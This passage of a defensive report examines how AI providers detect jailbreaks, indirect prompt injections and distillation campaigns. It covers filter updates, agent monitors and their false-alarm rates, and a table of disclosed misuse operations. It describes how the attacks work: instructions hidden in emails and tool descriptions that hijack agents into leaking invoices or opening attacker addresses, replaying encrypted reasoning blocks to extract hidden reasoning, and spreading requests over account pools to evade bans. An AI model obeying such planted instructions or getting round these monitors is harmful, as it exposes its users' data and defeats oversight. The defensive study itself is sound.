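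These series contained only attacks, but on the invented service fewer than one in five flags mark a real attack. An operator would therefore probably have to apply the method to a single suspicious account or remove most of the false alarms first.

### From a find to an updated filter

Once an analyst has confirmed a new jailbreak, the filter must be trained to block it, and one example may be enough to start with. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 variants per strategy, and trained an input filter on them. The success rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for modified versions. The paper assumes that the operator can identify harmful responses afterwards, which is the purpose of active monitoring.

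*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, a network and security company, updates the filters it provides to customers. Every night, a program collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. Analysts can add their own finds, which could include jailbreaks discovered through active monitoring.

Cisco gives each report a priority from 0 to 5:

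priority = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the importance of the attack technique, *M* the importance of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack and responding to it. High-scoring reports go to an analyst. A language model drafts the analysis, and the analyst checks the draft against the source, considers which harmless requests a new rule might block, and looks for existing rules that already cover the attack. The formula doesn't directly count how often the attack has appeared in customers' traffic, so an operator facing an active campaign would need another way to move the report up the queue.

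The quickest response is a signature, a rule that matches particular patterns of text. Analysts write it by hand, and Cisco runs it on its stored prompts to see what else it would block. Signatures suit jailbreaks that people copy from a template but are less useful when attackers reword the text. Peng and colleagues also tried text patterns, which worked well against the original strategies but noticeably worse against modified ones.

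Cisco therefore also trains its detection models on new examples. A program applies the new technique to many harmful requests, and several language models and human reviewers label the data. Swanda and colleagues point out that the error rate of the labels on harmless requests must be lower than the false positive rate they want to achieve. If 1% of those labels are wrong, an operator can't use them to check whether a filter's false positive rate is 0.1%.

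The new version first runs on stored prompts alongside the current one, and analysts examine cases where they disagree. It then runs in shadow mode in production. If its false positive rate, detection rate and flag rate are acceptable, Cisco gradually moves customers to it and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. Updating a model this way takes days to weeks. Swanda and colleagues don't report how many attacks the process has stopped or how long a typical signature takes.

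The shadow run can also prevent a false alarm about the trigger rate. Suppose the invented service's new filter flags 5,200 requests on an ordinary day instead of 4,896. If the operator keeps the old baseline, the extra 304 flags a day will set off the cumulative sum alarm on about the eighth day, even though the attacks haven't changed. The shadow run shows the new level in advance, so the operator can adjust the baseline on the day of the switch.

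Ming and colleagues report that from April to June 2026, Sangfor had to update its filter for 15 new threats, and a largely automatic system handled 14 of them. In the six cases they describe in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. The system failed on an attack in a language for which it couldn't generate good examples. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only single requests and single exchanges.

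People were still often the first to notice a new threat. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because they consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. The staff learned of new harmful subjects mainly from customers. A bank, for example, might notice requests for help with gambling that the filter had let through.

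Sangfor's system also searches for new subjects itself. It sets aside conversations that are unusually far in meaning from its training data, groups them, and alerts staff once a group reaches 30 conversations. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 threats this search found first.

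## Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

In an indirect prompt injection, the person using the model is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the attacker. The danger is greatest when the model runs as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page or send a message. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists the technique among the most common in the AI vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft.

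### Why the request looks normal

When an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the request is the same whether or not the email contains hidden instructions. A filter that checks only the user's words therefore can't detect the attack. The filter's trigger rate stays at its baseline, and the request doesn't appear among the rejected topics.

A filter that also reads the email might catch the attack, but it has far more text to check. If an agent reads 20 items to complete one task, and the filter wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless items (the invented service's rate for requests), about 7.7% of harmless tasks will contain a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The operator therefore has to decide whether to count flagged items or flagged tasks, because the rate per task can be nearly 20 times the rate per item.

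The clearest evidence of hidden instructions is often what the assistant does after reading them. It might open an address on an unfamiliar domain, call a tool unrelated to the request, or send data outside the company.

A log needs to include the details of each tool call, such as the recipient of an email, as well as the name of the tool. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded sessions in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool that the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the details of the call also had to match what the attacker had asked for.

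Even the destination of stolen data can look normal. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which a finance team's agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An attacker changes the service's description of its tool, which the agent reads as guidance. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent includes a summary of unpaid invoices in its call to the service. Default settings may produce no alert, because the company has approved the service and the agent has permission to read the invoices. An alarm for new domains would miss this attack, but an alarm for extra fields in the call might catch it.

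### What Microsoft and Google record

Microsoft (2026) announced in July that its email security product would look for prompt injections and quarantine the ones it was most confident about. This first check can happen before the assistant reads anything. An operator who watches only the assistant's logs won't see the quarantined attacks, so a wave of malicious emails may appear only in the mail system's figures.

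A classifier called Prompt Shields can check the text that reaches an assistant, and its alerts can appear in Microsoft's security portal. The audit log for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, has separate fields for direct and indirect attacks. According to Microsoft's documentation, "JailbreakDetected" applies to the user's prompt, and "XPIADetected" (XPIA stands for cross prompt injection attack) applies to a file, email or other resource that Copilot read. An analyst who counts only "JailbreakDetected" will miss indirect attacks.

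A later check takes place just before the agent acts, when a hijacked agent's planned action is visible but can still be stopped. Microsoft (2026) explains that in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, the planned action goes to Defender along with the action's parameters, the results of earlier steps and context such as the email that started the task. Defender then allows or blocks the action. A block appears in the agent's activity history and sends the security team an informational alert.

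Microsoft is also previewing a version for coding assistants and other agents on employees' computers. It scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which raises alerts without blocking anything, to check how accurate the alerts are. This helps an operator establish a baseline, but any real attack during that period will go ahead.

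Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar layers of defence for its assistant in Gmail and Docs. Classifiers discard emails and files containing malicious instructions, a filter removes suspicious links from responses, and the assistant requests confirmation before risky actions. When one of these defences stops an attack, the user gets a notification.

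The agent in Google's Chrome browser has a check aimed more directly at unusual actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but no text from the web page, so instructions hidden in the page can't reach it directly. Another check lets the agent open addresses it has written itself only if they are known and public. A classifier also scans every page for injections. The agent lists its steps in a work log, and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, adds that Chrome's history marks the pages the agent opened in the background.

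A rise in vetoes across many users could alert Google to an attack that the page classifier missed. But Parker presents the vetoes only as a defence and doesn't mention counting them.

Neither company appears to have published detection or false alarm rates for these defences. The 99.9% figure in Google's 2025 post is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence to measure its effect, but gives no results.

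### A test message

Suppose a company's security team emails an employee a harmless test message that looks like a delivery update. The message contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to open a web address outside the company, which leads to an empty page. The employee asks an assistant to summarize the message, and the assistant tries to open the address.

| Signal | What it records | Alert |
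|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate, filter on the user's request | One more request and no flag | None |
| Trigger rate, filter on the message | One flag if the filter recognises the instruction | An alert about this message, but almost no change in the daily rate |
| Rejected topics | Nothing, or one item under "prompt injection" if the filter blocks the message | None |
| Unusual response | A summary request, then an attempt to open a domain that no earlier summary had opened | New domain during a summary |

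In Copilot's log, JailbreakDetected should be false for the employee's request. XPIADetected should be true for the message if the detector recognised the instruction. If it didn't, the attempt to open the address is the only sign of the injection.

The new-domain alert needs a rule that combines the request with the action. Assistants routinely open web pages, so an alert based on the action alone couldn't distinguish this attempt from thousands of ordinary page visits.

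### How many alerts are false

Error rates published by independent researchers vary widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested injection filters on harmless tool outputs, the text that an agent gets back from its tools. In the first of the paper's two sets of outputs, one filter flagged nothing, while another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so an operator who had tested it on those would have greatly underestimated how often it flags harmless tool outputs. A typical false alarm was a confirmation that a password had changed.

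Operators can send flagged items to a slower, more accurate detector instead of blocking them. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that every false alarm then triggers another check, which takes about a second if a language model does it. With ProtectAI v2 as the first filter, nearly a third of the outputs would need this check.

Detectors that read an agent's actions also raise many false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several on records of completed sessions. One, a simple statistical model, scored sessions using which tools the agent had called and general features such as the number of calls. It gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would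 catch about 15 and raise about 188 false alarms. At the invented service's base rate of 0.1%, only about one alert in 250 would be real.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Like Chrome's separate model, it doesn't read the web page or email itself. They ran it with two different models on two collections of sessions, one called AgentDojo and the other, which is synthetic, called AgentDrift:

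| Model and test | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real, if 2% of sessions are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The best result, 32%, is rather uncertain. AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, so 3.8% is about 15 of them, and Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo. These figures also don't measure how well Google's version works, because it uses a different model and different instructions. They suggest that comparing actions with the user's goal detects most hijacked sessions, and that an operator should measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic before relying on this method.

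### Baselines for agents

Microsoft advises companies to establish how their agents normally behave and set alerts for new destinations, extra parameters and unusual queries. This is difficult because agents' behavior varies much more than that of filters. An agent that researches hotels may open a dozen new domains in one task. The same request can also lead to different steps on different days, because a language model generates its words, and therefore its actions, partly at random.

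The operator can reduce this variation by keeping a separate baseline for each kind of request. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 summaries a day and opens an outside address while writing 200 of them, with ordinary variation of 20%. Including sampling noise, the standard deviation is about 42. If 50 employees receive malicious messages and the assistant obeys all of them, the count rises to 250, which is only 1.2 standard deviations above normal. But if all 50 attempts go to one domain that the assistant has never opened while summarizing, a count by domain will reveal the attack after the first few. Attackers who use a popular website that the company already visits would avoid this alarm.

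A new feature can suddenly make the baseline useless. If an update lets the assistant follow links to write better summaries, the daily count might jump from 200 to 20,000 and set off the alarm without any attack. Once the operator has adjusted the baseline, sampling noise alone is about 126 a day, which is enough to hide 50 malicious attempts. The count by domain also becomes less useful, because summaries now constantly open new domains.

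Abbasi and colleagues measured something similar by hiding the names of tools from their detectors, as if the agent had acquired new ones. The simple statistical model wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions when every tool was familiar and 65.7% when every tool was unfamiliar. For a more complex detector that read the sequence of calls, the rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Part of the remedy was to hide some tool names during training as well, which kept the second detector's false positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

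Another detector handled unfamiliar tool names well but still needed different thresholds for different kinds of work. An operator should therefore run a new feature in something like Microsoft's audit mode first, and keep its alerts separate from those of existing features until the new feature's normal level is clear.

Chrome's separate model partly avoids the need for a historical baseline because it compares each action with the user's goal for that task. A sudden change in its vetoes would still need careful interpretation. Parker expects to adjust Chrome's limits on which websites an agent may use as Google learns how those limits affect people's tasks, and each adjustment could change the number of blocked actions.

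### Attacks on the public web

To find out whether people plant such instructions in practice, Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to flag text that was suspiciously out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

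The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments and were not very sophisticated. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. The archive also excludes most social media.

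Google's analysts found these pages by searching for them, and nothing in their account suggests that an assistant's filter or an unusual action alerted them to the pages. The scan also can't show how many of the pages an assistant ever read, or whether any assistant followed the instructions in them.

Outsiders have also found serious weaknesses. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found and reported a way to leak data from a Microsoft assistant through images, and Microsoft blocked it. Gavish lists four ways Google learns of new attacks: its human testers, automated tests, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. The list doesn't include alerts from users' traffic, though Google may use them in ways Gavish doesn't describe.

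Failed injections can give early warning of an attack, but they often leave no unusual action to detect. In the AgentDojo test, AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged 88.3% of the sessions in which the attack succeeded but only 6.3% of those in which it failed. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious emails and the assistant obeys ten. A monitor on actions has about ten chances to detect the attack, while a filter that reads the emails and recognises half of them will flag 500. The filter is probably the better early warning of a large, clumsy campaign, and the monitor is the better safeguard against emails that the filter misses.

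### Unusual or malicious

An unusual action can be harmless. If the supplier's email had contained a link to a delivery schedule, an assistant might have opened it to complete the summary, and the log would look the same as in the security team's test. Abbasi and colleagues included harmless sessions that are hard to distinguish from attacks, and their simple statistical model flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless ones.

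A malicious result can also look normal. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare suppliers and gets a detailed analysis that strongly recommends one of them. The advice is biased because the finance chief clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post weeks earlier. The assistant did what its user asked, contacted no strange domain and made no unusual tool call, so none of the three signals would be likely to reveal the bias.

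When an action sets off an alert, a human reviewer can read the request, the document and the attempted action together to check whether the document contained text addressed to the assistant, whether the outside address contained private data, and whether the user wanted the assistant to open it. The reviewer may have to search for some of this material. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Microsoft's guide to investigating AI incidents says the audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators have to retrieve from other systems.

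Reviewers can't read everything, though. The simple statistical model would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, which would take about 17 hours to review at five minutes each. Users can do some of the reviewing. Chrome's agent is designed to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message, and a user who says no effectively labels the action as unwanted within seconds. But a user may also reject an action caused by the agent's own error rather than an attack, or approve one out of habit.

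Review also keeps the operator from banning the victim of a real attack. An account that produces many flags from jailbreak attempts may deserve a ban, but when the instructions were hidden in a message, the flagged account belongs to the person attacked. The reviewer should instead look for the sender of the message, other employees who received it, and other sessions in which an assistant tried to open the same address.

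## Campaigns to copy a model through thousands of accounts

In a distillation campaign, the flagged account usually belongs to the attacker, but banning it achieves little if the attacker has thousands more. Each account can also look like an ordinary customer's, because the attacker needs good answers to ordinary questions to train another model. The operator therefore has to find out what the accounts have in common.

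### The campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude (requests and their responses) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek mainly wanted Claude's reasoning and its grading of other answers, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

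Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives figures for five more campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

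These add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times the February total. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the reasoning that the models produce before they answer, which OpenAI hides from users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users.

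One method exploited how OpenAI handles the model's reasoning between requests. As Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains, the customer's software receives the reasoning as an encrypted block and returns it with each later request, so OpenAI doesn't have to keep it. The attackers copied a block into a different conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same method on Claude.

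### Why content filters catch so little

In a prompt that Anthropic gives as typical of these campaigns, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. Any business might make the same request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, points out in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that all the common distillation methods also have harmless uses. People have good reasons to ask a model to show its reasoning, criticise an argument, grade answers or write training examples.

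If a campaign sends 50,000 harmless requests a day to the invented service, and the filter wrongly flags the usual 0.4% of them, the campaign adds 200 flags a day. That is less than one standard deviation of the daily count (255). The trigger rate falls slightly, from 0.490% to 0.485%, and the rejected topics hardly change.

Filters can block more of a campaign's requests when it concerns a dangerous subject. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Someone tracking only Fable's blocked cybersecurity requests might have seen them fall and wrongly concluded that the campaign was over.

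An operator can also build filters that detect extraction. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. If the invented service received all these requests in one day and counted each rejection as a flag, its daily flags would more than triple. Even if the rejections were spread over a month, they would add about 400 flags a day and set off the cumulative sum alarm on about the fifth day.

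This test run was probably the best chance to detect a distillation campaign early from filter activity, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the run lasted or whether anyone noticed it before the larger campaign began.

These campaigns can also produce unusual responses. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. A program could look for those tags, or for answers that show far more reasoning than usual. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has added a check that holds back streamed output if it might expose hidden reasoning. Such checks will sometimes catch legitimate users, such as a student who wants to see each step of a proof.

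### Signals across accounts

Anthropic's two reports describe five main signals that accounts are working together. None of them requires a harmful request, but each has innocent explanations:

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt | Many customers use the same app |
| Narrow topic concentration | Many accounts request the same kind of coding task | A specialist firm |
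| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in a coordinated pattern | Scheduled jobs |
| Shared payment methods | Several of DeepSeek's accounts paid the same way | A company pays for its staff |
| Linked infrastructure | Accounts connect through the same proxy network | A university or office network |

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measures repeated structure. One standard way is to break each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate the Jaccard similarity of two prompts:

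*J* = runs that appear in both prompts / runs that appear in either prompt

If two prompts have 100 runs each and share 60, *J* is 60/140, or 0.43, while unrelated prompts will score close to zero. But if each prompt also includes a long document and has 2,000 runs, the same 60 shared runs give a similarity of only 0.015, so it makes sense to compare the instructions separately from any documents. Attackers can also have a language model reword the instructions. Comparing meanings, as Clio does, will then work better than comparing words.

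The number of accounts that share a template matters more than the number of requests. If one account sends 50,000 similar requests, it's probably running one company's software. If 1,000 apparently unrelated accounts send 50 each, they may be part of a campaign, or they may all use the same popular coding tool. The operator can rule out many of these tools by keeping a list of their templates.

As with Clio's groups, a campaign stands out only if the topic is narrow. If the standard deviation of a topic's daily requests is 20% of its average, the campaign's 50,000 requests would raise a topic that normally gets 20,000 a day by 12.5 standard deviations, but a broad coding topic that gets 300,000 by only 0.8. Most of the campaigns targeted coding skills, which ordinary customers also use heavily, so even a large campaign could go unnoticed.

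To check timing, an operator can count the minutes in which two accounts are both active. Suppose each account is active for 60 minutes, scattered at random over an eight-hour working day. Two unrelated accounts would overlap by about 7.5 minutes on average (60 × 60 / 480), so an overlap of 50 minutes would be strong evidence that they are connected. Many unrelated customers schedule jobs to start on the hour, so the operator should leave those minutes out.

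Shared payment methods and network addresses link accounts directly. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a program can put all three in one group even though A and C have neither in common. But one widely used address can wrongly group thousands of unrelated accounts.

Combining the signals is of limited help, because a single honest company could produce all five. Its employees may use the same software, work on the same tasks at the same hours, share a card and connect through one office network. Accounts that clearly work together remain suspicious only if they hide who is behind them, using false names or stolen cards.

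### Finding a campaign and naming its owner

Repeated prompts and synchronised timing might show an operator that 1,000 accounts belong to the same campaign, but not who controls them.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to companies using network addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the request details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans.

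Linked infrastructure can show that accounts belong together and help identify their owner, but it can be misleading when several companies use the same reseller. When Anthropic investigated Alibaba's accounts, it found that some were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all of that group's requests to Alibaba would have been wrong.

Anthropic doesn't say which signal first revealed any of the campaigns. The synchronised traffic and shared payments in the DeepSeek campaign are plausible warning signs, but no published evidence shows that they came first. Investigators may have noticed them only after something else drew their attention to the accounts.

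### How the campaigns hide

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies mostly use proxy services, which resell access through accounts of their own. The number of accounts can make each one look unremarkable. These are rough averages from the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed:

| Traffic | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | 860 |
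| Zhipu, extracting reasoning over ten days | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on customers' requests | 5,380 | 6 |
| OpenAI's campaign, 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 | 2 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would have caught the typical Alibaba or Zhipu account but not the others. The averages may make accounts look less active than they were, because some may have lasted only a few days before others replaced them. OpenAI's figure also counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern.

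Banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. New accounts have no history, so an operator that compares each account with its own past behaviour has to start again. The operator can still track the campaign by counting requests that use the same template, because the template can stay the same when the accounts change. The count might drop for a day after a ban and then recover.

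Proxy services also mix distillation requests with other customers' requests. Anthropic found one network doing this while managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. If only a tenth of each account's requests belong to the campaign, an analyst who reads ten requests from one account will find about one campaign request. But mixing doesn't change the total number of requests that share the template, so counting them across the whole service still works.

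Passing on real customers' requests is harder to detect. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. These people wrote their own requests on whatever subjects they liked, so the prompts probably shared no template or narrow topic. The main evidence would then be the accounts and network connections, unless Moonshot later sent requests to extract Claude's reasoning.

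A company may be able to copy a model without contacting it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other apps. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Anthropic could try to detect the resellers, but it couldn't find SenseTime by monitoring traffic to Claude, because other people had sent the requests.

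Distillers also divide their traffic among providers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that companies do this deliberately and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. If the campaign on the invented service were split equally among five providers, each would see 10,000 requests a day instead of 50,000. In the narrow topic that normally gets 20,000 requests a day, that would be a rise of 2.5 standard deviations, too small to trigger an alarm set at three. The providers could still detect the campaign by sharing templates or network addresses, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they share information about these campaigns.

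### How early the warnings came

The MiniMax campaign is the best example of early detection. Anthropic says it detected the campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's knowledge of this switch suggests that its staff were following the campaign closely, although they could have reconstructed the switch from logs afterwards.

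Anthropic detected the campaign before the model's release, but doesn't give the date or say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place. If MiniMax had 12 million of them by then, a ban would have prevented little of the copying.

Anthropic says that catching this campaign early gave it an unusually full view of how such campaigns develop, from data collection to the launch of a model. But the other company keeps collecting answers while an operator watches.

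Anthropic gives no detection dates for DeepSeek or Moonshot in its February report, or for any of the campaigns in its September report. The periods in the September report are when the traffic occurred, and Anthropic may have noticed it later. Anthropic must have detected at least part of Alibaba's campaign while it was under way, because Alibaba changed accounts after the ban.

According to OpenAI, the activity began at a low level in the first week of July, rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July, when the company had fully disrupted it. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, that OpenAI "first spotted" the activity on 1 July. But OpenAI itself refers only to the "earliest observed activity", and it may have found the early requests later by searching its logs.

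OpenAI took 27 days to stop the campaign if it noticed it on 1 July, or three or four days if the sharp rise was the first warning. The second possibility seems more likely, because The Tribune says that further investigation after the rise uncovered the wider group of 15,000 users.

Even the sharp rise would not have shown up in a count of all traffic, because 8,000 extra requests a day would increase the invented service's total by only 0.8%. But customers presumably almost never ask a model to decrypt and transcribe a block of its own hidden reasoning, so a count of those requests alone would jump from near zero to thousands a day.

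### Honest customers who look like distillers

A firm that tests language models may send the same instruction with thousands of different questions, and a data-processing firm might do the same with invoices. Either could spread the work over several accounts to avoid rate limits. Requests from both would have a repeated structure and a narrow topic. The Frontier Model Forum describes grading in particular as both a common research practice and a way to copy a model's judgement.

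Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July by giving one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers told the companies about the weakness. They used nearly the same technique as the campaign against OpenAI, at about the same time, so a detector that looked only for the technique might well flag them too. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests it counted them among the 15,000 users.

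The base-rate problem applies to accounts as well as requests. If the invented service has 100,000 honest accounts and a campaign uses 273, as Zhipu's did, and a detector catches 90% of the campaign's accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, only about 20% of the accounts it flags will belong to the campaign. Judging groups of linked accounts instead of single ones should help, but a mistake could then affect every employee of an honest company.

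The operator can reduce the harm from mistakes by giving suspicious users a chance to verify their identity. Anthropic sometimes requires this and bans those who fail. An honest evaluator can pass the check, although one who values anonymity may leave instead.

The three agencies recommend subtly altering a model's answers when a provider suspects distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. This could be much worse for honest customers than blocking them. A blocked customer knows that something has gone wrong and can appeal, but a testing firm that received altered answers might publish incorrect results without ever finding out why they were wrong.

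### How reliable the accusations are

Nearly all the public evidence comes from companies that compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for American restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported. These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic has logs that aren't public. But it hasn't published the technical details that it says identify particular researchers, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

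OpenAI has published even less about who was responsible. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and says it doesn't know whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more, citing security. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked.

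OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's model to develop its Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that month that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial came two months before OpenAI's disclosure, so it doesn't address OpenAI's specific claims. Moonshot did not respond when The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) covered those claims on 1 October.

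PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a White House memo making similar accusations of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander". Anthropic's two reports include no replies from the accused companies.

The agencies' advisory gives the accusations some support. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI), and Anthropic accuses all of these except StepFun. However, the agencies may have relied partly on data from the same American companies, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

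The missing error rates are a bigger problem than the disputed attributions for an operator deciding whether to copy these methods. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many honest accounts its detectors flagged or how many bans it later reversed. Their examples show that links between accounts can reveal a campaign, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

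It is also unknown how many campaigns went undetected. The disclosed cases may be the easiest to find, such as Alibaba's, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day. A company that sent a few thousand varied requests a day through many resellers could have avoided every signal described in Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic's totals would then not include it.

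## How published misuse operations were first noticed

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on people they have banned for spying, fraud, propaganda and other misuse. These reports mostly describe what the attackers did, but some mention how the company found them. They are probably the best public evidence on whether filter activity gives early warning in practice, although the companies wrote them for other purposes.

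### Twelve cases

The table below covers 12 operations and leaves out distillation. The cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 report. The selection favours cases in which the company names the first warning, and it includes several kinds of misuse. The sample isn't representative, so the table doesn't show how often each type of warning comes first. The companies' own selections aren't representative either. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found.

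| Activity | Company | Date | First warning | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research through an unauthorised platform | Anthropic | May 2026 | Filter block | Grant application, research probably under way |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Anthropic | Fake news site registered May 2026 | Internal detections | About 1,000 fake accounts |
| Articles for Russian state media | Anthropic | Active by September 2025 | Internal detections | Published and broadcast |
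| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Sites set up in mid-2025 | Investigators' search | At least 8,913 articles, little engagement |
| Missile software in Yemen | Anthropic | Reported September 2026 | Investigators' search | Test launch, apparently failed |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Reported September 2026 | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Daily broadcasts |
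| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Reported September 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | Posted, no real audience |
| Scams from Poipet, Cambodia | OpenAI | Reported July 2026 | Tip from WhatsApp | Possibly hundreds of targets |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | Detected September 2025 | Not stated ("suspicious activity") | Break-ins at government targets |
| Malware by Russian-speaking criminals | OpenAI | Reported October 2025 | Not stated | Code written, use unconfirmed |
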